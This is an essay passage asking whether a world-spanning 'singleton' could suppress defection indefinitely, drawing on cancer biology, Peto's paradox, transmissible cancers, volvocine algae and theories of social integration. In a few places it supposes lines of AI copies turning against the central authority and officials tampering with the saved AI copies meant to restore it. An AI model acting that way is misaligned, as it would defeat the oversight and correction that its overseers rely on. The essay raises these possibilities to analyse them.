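Even a singleton that began with honest police would have to keep them honest for as long as it lasted, which some writers think could be millions of years. Living things have suppressed defection for far longer, but animals have done it through a long succession of bodies, each of which died.

### Cancer in small and large animals

Cancer is the best-studied failure to suppress defection. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) treats it as natural selection inside the body. Healthy cells limit their own division and share resources. A mutant cell that divides faster, or survives when it should have killed itself, leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and further mutations can make some of those descendants grow faster still. Selection favours these cells while the body lives, but nearly all tumours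 die with it.

The same study used 16,049 autopsy records from zoos, aquariums and similar institutions, covering 292 species. In the average mammal species, about 10 per cent of animals had a malignant tumour when they died, compared with about 4 per cent in the average bird or reptile species. Individual species differed much more. About 63 per cent of ferrets had a benign or malignant tumour, but fewer than 1 in 250 black-footed penguins did. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) counted only cancers that contributed to an animal's death. Across 191 species of zoo mammal, the rate ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial.

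A body with more cells should be more likely to get cancer. If each cell has a chance *p* of becoming cancerous, and one cancerous cell is enough, a body with *n* cells gets cancer with a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, a body of 10,000 cells has a 1 per cent chance of cancer and one of three million cells has a 95 per cent chance. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that real species don't follow this pattern. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but they don't get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. It is relevant to a singleton because a world state would have more members than any earlier society, and so more potential defectors.

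Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) challenged the paradox in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, which analysed 263 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and found that larger species do get more cancer. Critics replied within months that the paradox never required cancer rates to stay flat as size increases. Simons (2025), in *Paradox's relevance is off the scale*, points out that the cancer rate in this analysis rises only from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If the formula applied with the same *p* for every species, an animal with 3,000 times as many cells as one with a 2.5 per cent risk would be practically certain to get cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, add that Butler's team itself concludes that large species evolved better control of cell growth. In that team's model,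 the Asian elephant has about as much cancer as expected in an animal a tenth of its size.

There are too few data to settle how steeply cancer increases with body size. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven sets of zoo records. Malignant tumours were slightly more common in larger species of mammals and amphibians, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common in larger mammals. Many species had so few autopsies that a different sample could have changed the result. Still, the dispute is over a small increase, and nobody in it argues that cancer rises in proportion to the number of cells.

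Large species seem to keep cancer in check through better defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses a study that links the bowhead whale's long life and cancer resistance to unusually good DNA maintenance. Across mammals, according to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, the number of mutations that body cells accumulate varies only about 3-fold, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

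Within a species, however, larger individuals do get more cancer. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter people, and that large dog breeds die of it more often than small ones. Large breeds may be more prone to it because breeders enlarged them faster than their defences could evolve. A singleton that joined 200 states within a few decades might have the same problem, because it would have to control a huge population with institutions that had developed in smaller ones.

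Bodies wear out, but this doesn't show that suppression of defection must eventually fail. Defences against cancer use energy, and Dujon's team expects selection for them to weaken as animals age. A mouse that could resist cancer for fifty years would gain almost nothing if an owl was likely to eat it within two. Selection therefore did little to favour bodies that could suppress defection forever, but the founders of a singleton could choose to devote the resources needed for much stronger defences.

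### Defectors that outlive their hosts

Dogs have a contagious cancer that spreads when living tumour cells pass between them during mating. Baez-Ortega (2019) traced 546 of these tumours to a single dog that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. The dog probably lived in Asia or Europe, according to the University of Cambridge's *The curious tale of the cancer ‘parasite’ that sailed the seas*, and its cancer has since spread to almost every continent. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* estimates that a clam cancer has also outlived its first host, by more than 200 years.

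Even these tumours deteriorate. The dog tumour's cells reproduce without sex, so they can't combine the undamaged parts of two genomes, and harmful mutations tend to build up. Baez-Ortega raises the possibility that the tumour is becoming less fit, despite its worldwide spread. The tumour has replaced some of its own material with material from its hosts. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* reports that its cells have taken in dogs' mitochondria at least five times, and *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* reports that they have also absorbed a large piece of nuclear DNA.

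In South Africa, Cape honeybee workers invade other colonies and lay eggs there instead of foraging. They can produce daughters without mating. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* describes how the invaded colony loses its queen, dwindles and dies, while the intruders' offspring move on to other nests. All the invaders in the region descend from one worker, according to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, and they have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours, calls the invasion a contagious "social cancer".

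The invading bees are nearly clones, so they have little evolutionary reason to compete with each other. The high relatedness that keeps an animal's cells cooperating can therefore also unite defectors. A line of AI copies that turned against a singleton might have the same advantage.

The tumour and the bees both need a supply of new hosts, but a defector within a singleton would have no other singleton to move to. This might restrain people, since an official who ruined the world's only government could not take the money to another country. But most cancers can't leave the body either, and they kill it anyway, because selection favours whichever cells multiply fastest at the time. An official who expects to die before the collapse would likewise have an incentive to defect. And a singleton would still contain many provinces, companies and computer networks, which a defector could exploit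 one after another.

Some defectors last because they do limited damage. Many house mice carry the *t* haplotype, a group of linked genes that violates fair meiosis. A male with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his young, instead of half. Mice that inherit two copies usually die as embryos or, if male, are sterile. As the haplotype becomes more common, more mice inherit two copies, which keeps it from taking over. It has probably persisted for more than a million years without driving house mice extinct.

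A singleton wouldn't have to suppress every kind of defection. It could survive a good deal of smuggling and tax evasion, but by Bostrom's definition it could not tolerate defectors strong enough to overthrow the central agency. Bourke remarks that any major transition can introduce a new conflict, as sex did when it gave genes an opportunity to cheat in meiosis. In a singleton, the new conflict would be over who controlled the centre, because the winner would have no outside opponent.

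### Starting again from one cell

Because each puppy grows from a single egg, a dog with tumours can still have healthy puppies. This helps explain how dogs persist even though each dog's defences eventually fail. But only selection among puppies can remove a mutation in the egg itself, so renewal depends on having many offspring as well as on starting from one cell.

Replacing worn-out parts is less effective. The lining of the gut renews itself every few days, but people still get bowel cancer because the new cells come from long-lived stem cells that accumulate mutations. A government that changes its ministers every five years has the same weakness if one party committee always chooses them.

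A singleton has no such restart unless its founders build one. Its constitution might require all offices to lapse every fifty years, with an assembly chosen by lot appointing new officials under the original rules. If AI systems ran the government, technicians could restore saved copies. Either way, the people or systems in power would have to let the restart happen. Unlike the cells in a dog's liver, which can't prevent its eggs from starting again, a corrupt government could cancel the assembly or tamper with the saved copies. Other people might also seize power during the changeover, and each restart would reproduce any fault in the original constitution.

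### Whether the parts can leave

Suppression might matter less if the parts could no longer live on their own. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that this dependence makes transitions hard to reverse. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus, and honeybee workers have lost the ability to mate. Reversal remains possible in principle, but each such loss makes it less likely.

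In 2014 the biologists Eric Libby and William Ratcliff described how returning to life as a single cell can become a disadvantage early in a transition. Some traits act as ratchets because they help cells in a group but harm cells that live alone. In laboratory yeast that grows in clusters, for example, some cells die early, which helps a cluster break into more pieces, each of which can grow into a new cluster. A cell that went back to living alone with the same tendency to die would leave fewer descendants. As a lineage accumulates such traits, its cells gain less by leaving the group.

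Reversals do occur, mostly where the parts are less specialised. Brewer's yeast lives as single cells but descends from fungi that grew as many-celled threads. Several lineages of sweat bee have gone from living in small colonies back to nesting alone, which was possible because their workers had not become a permanently different caste. No species with highly specialised queens and workers is clearly known to have returned to solitary life, although some parasitic ants have lost their workers and now live in the colonies of other ants.

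Part of the apparent irreversibility comes from how a transition is defined. As Bourke explains, Boomsma dates a transition from when the helpers' bodies become irreversibly committed to helping. Sweat bees that return to solitary life therefore don't count as a reversal, because by this definition they never made the transition.

The dog tumour is a more awkward case because its cells descend from an animal whose ancestors had been multicellular for more than half a billion years, yet they now live as single-celled parasites. They still need dogs to survive, which limited where they could go but didn't keep them cooperating.

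Provinces could leave a world state much more easily than liver cells can leave a body. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its fifteen republics already had their own parliaments, ministries and borders. They left even though their economies depended heavily on each other, and output fell sharply afterwards. A singleton whose provinces kept working governments could break up just as fast, however much they traded with one another.

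### Copying without errors

A singleton could have a large advantage over an animal because computers can store and copy information far more accurately than cells copy DNA. Suppose a singleton's laws and the programs that apply them take up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a year. If the archive instead kept three copies and once a year corrected any bit that differed from the other two, an error would survive only if the same bit flipped in two copies in the same year. That would happen somewhere in the file about once every 330 years. With five copies, the same bit would have to flip in three of them, which would happen about once every 100 million years.

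This protection takes few resources, but it works only against independent errors. A fault in the checking software or an intruder with the right passwords could damage all five copies at once.

As a further protection, Bostrom suggests encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine. A mutant cell, by contrast, can survive and become a tumour. Software minds could also keep backups in scattered places so that no single accident would destroy them.

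*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed statements of many different values perfectly. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Institutions based on it could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would produce lock-in, in which some values or institutions can no longer be changed. Human founders have to rely on successors who may want something else, but an AI official need not grow old, and the institution can restore it from a saved copy.

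The argument is about what would be feasible, and it applies to cruel values as well as kind ones. It also addresses a gap in earlier writing. The blog Cold Takes had claimed that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists this claim among the weakest parts of the series it appeared in and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

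Distance makes control harder, since a message to a colony in another star system takes years to arrive. Bostrom proposes that a singleton give colonists a lasting desire to obey and have them check that their descendants share it. It would require stricter checks as technology improved, so the chance of defection would approach zero. He adds that a singleton could delay colonising space until it had the technology for these measures.

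### Changes that error correction cannot stop

Bostrom concedes that error correction doesn't stop the changes that come from growth, learning and new combinations of programs. These changes could make a mind ruthless even if its original code was copied without error.

Circumstances can also change what a law means while its text stays the same. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and its drafters never imagined that minds could be copied. If a citizen then makes a million copies of herself the night before an election, the text, though perfectly preserved, doesn't settle whether she and her copies get one vote between them or one each.

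The singleton could keep a saved copy of one of the authors and ask her what she meant. She would first have to learn what copying is and how society had come to depend on it, which might change her opinions. Deleting her afterwards and starting from the saved file next time would stop such changes from accumulating. But each new copy would know what had happened since she was saved only from her briefing, so whoever wrote it could influence her answer.

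A ban on all such changes would create what Bostrom calls a "fossilized world", which he thinks undesirable in itself. It might also be unsafe, because a government that couldn't learn would be badly prepared for a new disease or an unfamiliar weapon. Any singleton that keeps learning must accept some risk that its values or institutions will change in ways its founders would have opposed.

### A small risk over a million years

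Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over a long time. Suppose a singleton has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a failure from which it never recovers, such as a successful revolt or a permanent break-up. Very few states have been that secure. The formula for cancer, with years in place of cells, gives the singleton's chance of failing within a given time. Over 1,000 years the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Over 1,000,000 years failure is practically certain. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the singleton would need a yearly risk of about one in 10 million.

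The result can change if the risk falls over time, as Bostrom expects for defection by distant colonies, but the risk has to approach zero quickly.

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Chance of failure within 1,000 years | Within 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | Practically 100% |
| Halves every century | 18% | 18% |
| Falls to a half in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on | 25% | 62% |

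If the risk halves every century, nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and a singleton that survives them will probably last. In the bottom row, the risk also approaches zero, but so slowly that the singleton would still eventually fail.

Nobody knows what the yearly risk would be, and this uncertainty affects the answer more than the arithmetic does. Suppose the founders think there is a 10 per cent chance that their design has a yearly risk of one in 10 million, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 0.1 per cent. The singleton's chance of lasting a million years is then about 9 per cent, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the lower risk is correct.

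## What the parts lose when a larger individual forms

A singleton could last a million years and still be bad for the people or AIs inside it. In past transitions, the parts stopped reproducing independently and often became simpler. Humans have joined larger and larger societies with little sign of either change, so a singleton might not require them.

### How cells give up their own fitness

*Volvox carteri*, a volvocine alga, is a ball of about 2,000 small body cells and up to 16 large reproductive cells. The body cells keep the colony afloat with their whip-like flagella and never divide. *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life* (Michod, 2007) explains how cells that leave no offspring could evolve.

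Michod treats fitness as survival multiplied by reproduction. Suppose a cell that splits its effort evenly scores 0.4 for each, because it wastes effort switching between swimming and dividing. Its fitness is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a colony of such cells has the same fitness. Now suppose half the cells only swim, scoring 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction, while the other half only reproduce, scoring 0 and 1. Each cell would have a fitness of zero by itself, but the colony averages 0.5 on both counts, which gives it a fitness of 0.25. The general rule is

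colony's fitness = average fitness of its cells − Cov(*v*, *b*)

Here *v* is a cell's contribution to survival and *b* its contribution to reproduction. Their covariance, Cov(*v*, *b*), is negative when cells that do more of one do less of the other. In the example it is −0.25, so the colony's entire fitness comes from the division of labour. Michod calls this a transfer of fitness from the cell to the group. If the all-rounders had scored 0.6 on both, their colony would have had a fitness of 0.36, and specialising would have lowered it.

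Size affects which arrangement is better. In all volvocine algae, the cells in a colony are clones, but only the larger species have body cells, so relatedness can't fully explain why body cells exist. A cell uses the same internal structures to anchor its flagella and to divide. After the cell detaches these structures from its flagella, the flagella can keep beating for up to five rounds of division, enough to make a colony of 32 cells. If every cell in a much larger colony reproduced at once, the colony would start to sink before the cells finished dividing.

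In *V. carteri*, the gene *regA* stops the body cells from growing, so they can't divide. When a mutation disables the gene, these cells can reproduce again, but they lose their flagella and the colony survives less well. Even before losing its flagella, a mutant cell swims with about 40 per cent less force than a normal cell, although the two strains may also differ in other genes. Michod and Aurora Nedelcu traced *regA* to a gene that probably helped a single-celled ancestor delay reproduction in poor conditions, a delay that became permanent for most cells in *V. carteri*.

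Gao, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, describe the same change more generally. Simple species survive and reproduce at different times, whereas complex animals have permanent lines of body cells. In their model, this permanence evolves only under certain conditions, including that changing a cell's type burdens the organism. Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, describes another explanation for the split, in which body cells do the work that damages DNA so that reproductive cells can avoid it.

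### Simpler parts

A free-living cell has to find food, move, defend itself and reproduce. A skin cell mainly has to hold on to its neighbours, since the blood brings its food and other cells do the rest. McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether cells in bodies therefore have fewer types of internal parts. McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, gives these averages:

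| Kind of cell | Types of parts, beyond a standard set |
|---|---|
| Free-living single cells | 4.55 |
| Choanoflagellates, close relatives of animals | 3.98 |
| Animal cells | 2.39 |
| Chlorophytes, green algae related to land plants | 3.51 |
| Land plant cells | 2.22 |

McShea assumed that every cell had the standard set of parts, such as mitochondria, unless biologists had reported that one was absent. He counted the other parts from published photographs and descriptions, which leave out many parts, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the numbers themselves.

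McShea finds signs of the same "complexity drain" in colonies. Among bryozoans, small sea animals that live in colonies, each member has fewer kinds of anatomical parts in species whose members differ more from each other. Social insects in large colonies with many castes tend to be smaller and have a narrower range of behaviour. McShea suggests that natural selection removes parts that are no longer useful, but says he has no direct evidence. Simplification may also protect the whole, because parts that can pursue their own advantage can destroy it, as cancer cells do. He calls the process "machinification" because the parts become more reliable but less flexible, like those of a machine.

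### Jobs that people can change

Human specialisation is mostly behavioural, and people can usually reverse it. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but, as McShea remarks, a fireman occasionally becomes a piano player. Some jobs suit certain bodies, as basketball suits tall people, and changing profession gets harder with age. But no human occupation requires the kind of permanently different body that some ant castes have.

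McShea also finds little sign that people have lost parts. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, which could mean that life in large societies demands less of them, but he doesn't consider this conclusive. He thinks a person could still survive alone in the wild, which none of our cells could do. Carmel argues that people can no longer leave their societies, but this argument is about skills, which people can relearn, whereas a worker ant can't regrow her ovaries.

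Reproduction is not very specialised in humans either. Women bear the children, but they can do most other work throughout their lives, and in many societies men also invest heavily in raising children. Almost any small group of people would include some who could have children, so it could found a new society. McShea reports that Carl Simpson found a strong link between specialised breeders and other specialists in colonial animals. Corals have neither, while bryozoan colonies have breeders, feeders and defenders. Human societies have no breeding caste, so they must have developed their division of labour in some other way.

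### What a singleton would require

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires neither loss. Citizens of a world republic could have children and change jobs as they do now. But the parts would have to lose the power to overthrow the central agency. This would be a serious loss for a large state, which could no longer keep an army strong enough to resist. Most individual citizens would lose much less, because they have never had such power.

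A singleton might still simplify its members to protect itself. Bostrom suggests that one might become perpetually stable if it had good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. A government that could remove its subjects' ability to want a revolution would be simplifying them roughly as selection simplified the cells of animals.

Shulman's groups of AI copies, whose members accept deletion, would resemble an animal more closely. An employer could even save computing time by removing abilities that the copies don't need for their job. But competition between employers could cause this without a singleton, and a singleton could forbid it.

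### Carmel's four predictions

Carmel thinks a cultural transition is under way even though people haven't given up reproduction. Carmel therefore looks for other changes in the relationship between people and their societies, and makes four predictions about what happens as societies become more complex.

| Prediction | Possible test | Problem with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Society controls its members more | Count new regulations each year | Some regulations protect people from the government |
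| Society meets more of its members' needs for food, health and safety | Count government ministries and departments over time | A ministry may achieve very little |
| Society wins more of its disputes with individuals | Survey the results of trials between the state and individuals | Governments may bring only the cases they expect to win |
| Population size depends less on climate | Compare records of climate and population | Better farming methods could have the same effect |

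Carmel proposes the tests for control, needs and disputes. Carmel gives no detailed test for the climate prediction, but the comparison in the table follows directly from that prediction.

The prediction about control is the easiest to refute, because Carmel also expects control to fall only suddenly, after a conquest, an internal break-up or a natural disaster. A gradual relaxation in a stable country would count against the prediction. Britain had not collapsed when it stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and partly decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967. But it has also introduced many regulations since then, so whether control has fallen overall depends on what researchers count.

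Carmel describes two opposing views of what happens to people as their societies grow. In one, they become safer, better educated and freer. In the other, which Carmel associates with writers such as Kafka and Orwell, they lose autonomy and become parts of a machine. Carmel suggests that both views may describe the same process, in which society looks after its members better and controls them more tightly, much as a body protects its cells.

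That may be true of many modern states. But a country could fulfil all four predictions by becoming richer and better governed, without becoming an individual in the biologists' sense. The predictions don't cover whether societies leave offspring or whether selection acts on them as wholes.

### Cities without kings

Nejad Kourki's counterexamples to Carmel's prediction about control come from Graeber and Wengrow's *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). Some of the main ones are cities in Ukraine and Moldova, the earliest dating from about 4100 BC. Graeber and Wengrow describe them as just as large and old as the cities of Mesopotamia. Mesopotamian cities grew up around temples and later palaces, but the Ukrainian sites were laid out in great circles, apparently without a central authority.

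The residents of one site, Nebelivka, may have governed themselves through meetings in assembly houses, according to emptywheel's *The Rise of Cities in Eurasia* (2023). The same post mentions that some excavators think people used these sites for only part of the year or came as pilgrims. If so, the sites are weaker evidence, because a seasonal gathering needs less government than a permanent city.

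Teotihuacan, in Mexico, may be a better example because it seems to have changed direction. Axios' *A new history of humanity offers hope for a new future* (2021) summarises the argument that the city's people first built grand palaces and temples, then turned away from central control and built good housing for almost everyone. According to Reason's *Book Review*, Uruk seems to have alternated between periods with rulers and centuries when its people rejected them. Carmel treats Uruk as an early case of central government. Reason's review also mentions Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley, which has no evident palaces, though scholars disagree about how its people governed it.

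A missing palace doesn't prove that people were free, because a council or a strict religion can control people closely without leaving ruins that archaeologists would recognise. These cities were also tiny compared with a world of billions. But Nejad Kourki needs to show only that complexity and control are not inevitably linked. If Graeber and Wengrow are right about Teotihuacan, a large city reduced central control without first collapsing, which Carmel's prediction rules out.

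### Whether integration makes people freer

Heylighen also thinks society is becoming more like an organism, but he expects its members to gain freedom. He argues that an integrated society offers more occupations to choose from and more ways to travel and communicate. It also has less need to monitor people closely, because they become better at managing their own affairs. He compares its rules to a traffic code. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, and in return they can travel almost anywhere quickly and safely.

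He knows that talk of a social organism reminds people of Hitler and Stalin, but he blames totalitarian government on rulers who wanted to keep their privileges. He expects global integration to restrain such rulers, since organisations find it harder to dominate each other when they are interdependent. He also argues that the Soviet economy was unlike an organism because it lacked feedback. Its planners could not work out how many shoes people needed, and they paid little attention to what their orders achieved.

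He thinks a society in which everyone thought alike would also work badly. An ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the trail, and he believes a society likewise benefits when people choose their own paths.

The traffic code is a favourable example because few drivers care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. People care much more about which religion their children learn at school, and a worldwide rule on that would be a far greater loss for some of them than for others.

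The argument from diversity also has a gap, because efficiency may require a society's members to differ without requiring them to be free. A human body depends on having some 200 types of cell, but no cell chooses its type. A society could have thousands of occupations and assign everyone to one at birth. An inefficient global tyranny might also survive, since it would have no more successful rival.

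Heylighen would let hermits and small communes drop out if they did no harm. He expects few people to do so, because they would give up medical care, security and company. But the more people depend on what society provides, the more a government can demand from them before they would rather leave.

Even Bostrom's singleton that enforces only a few background conditions might not avoid these problems. It could ban weapons capable of destroying civilisation and otherwise leave people to live as they liked. But to stop every serious threat, it would have to detect threats, which might require constant surveillance, even if nobody noticed it. It would also have the power to add more conditions later.

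Philosophers disagree about whether unused power makes people less free. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition think it does if the powerful could interfere whenever they pleased, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, people under a minimal singleton would be free only if they could control what it did. Bostrom allows for singletons whose inhabitants choose the goals, but his definition doesn't require it, and he says that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

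### Cells and persons

A human red blood cell loses its nucleus as it matures, and nobody thinks this is bad for the cell, because cells have no interests that we know of. Biologists can call a transition successful without asking whether it was good for the cells. We couldn't judge a singleton that way, because people have interests and AIs may too. Even if humanity completed a transition in individuality with very little conflict and excellent coordination, this would not show that the result was good for its members.

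The colony in Michod's calculation does best when every cell has zero fitness on its own, and there is no reason to regret this. But if a world government made its economy more productive by assigning each child to one job for life, the gain in output would not settle whether it had treated the children well.

Biological fitness is also different from welfare. Many people choose not to have children and live happily. A government that forbade the same people to have children would wrong them, even if the number of births stayed the same. Spencer concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members, and not the other way round, because only its members feel.

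AI copies are a harder case because nobody knows whether they would have interests. If they had none, deleting them might be no worse than shedding skin cells, but otherwise a group that deleted a million copies every evening might be doing something terrible. The copies' willingness to be deleted would be little reassurance if their employer had trained them to accept it. Concern seems most justified for emulations of human brains, which might care about their own futures as much as the people they were copied from do.
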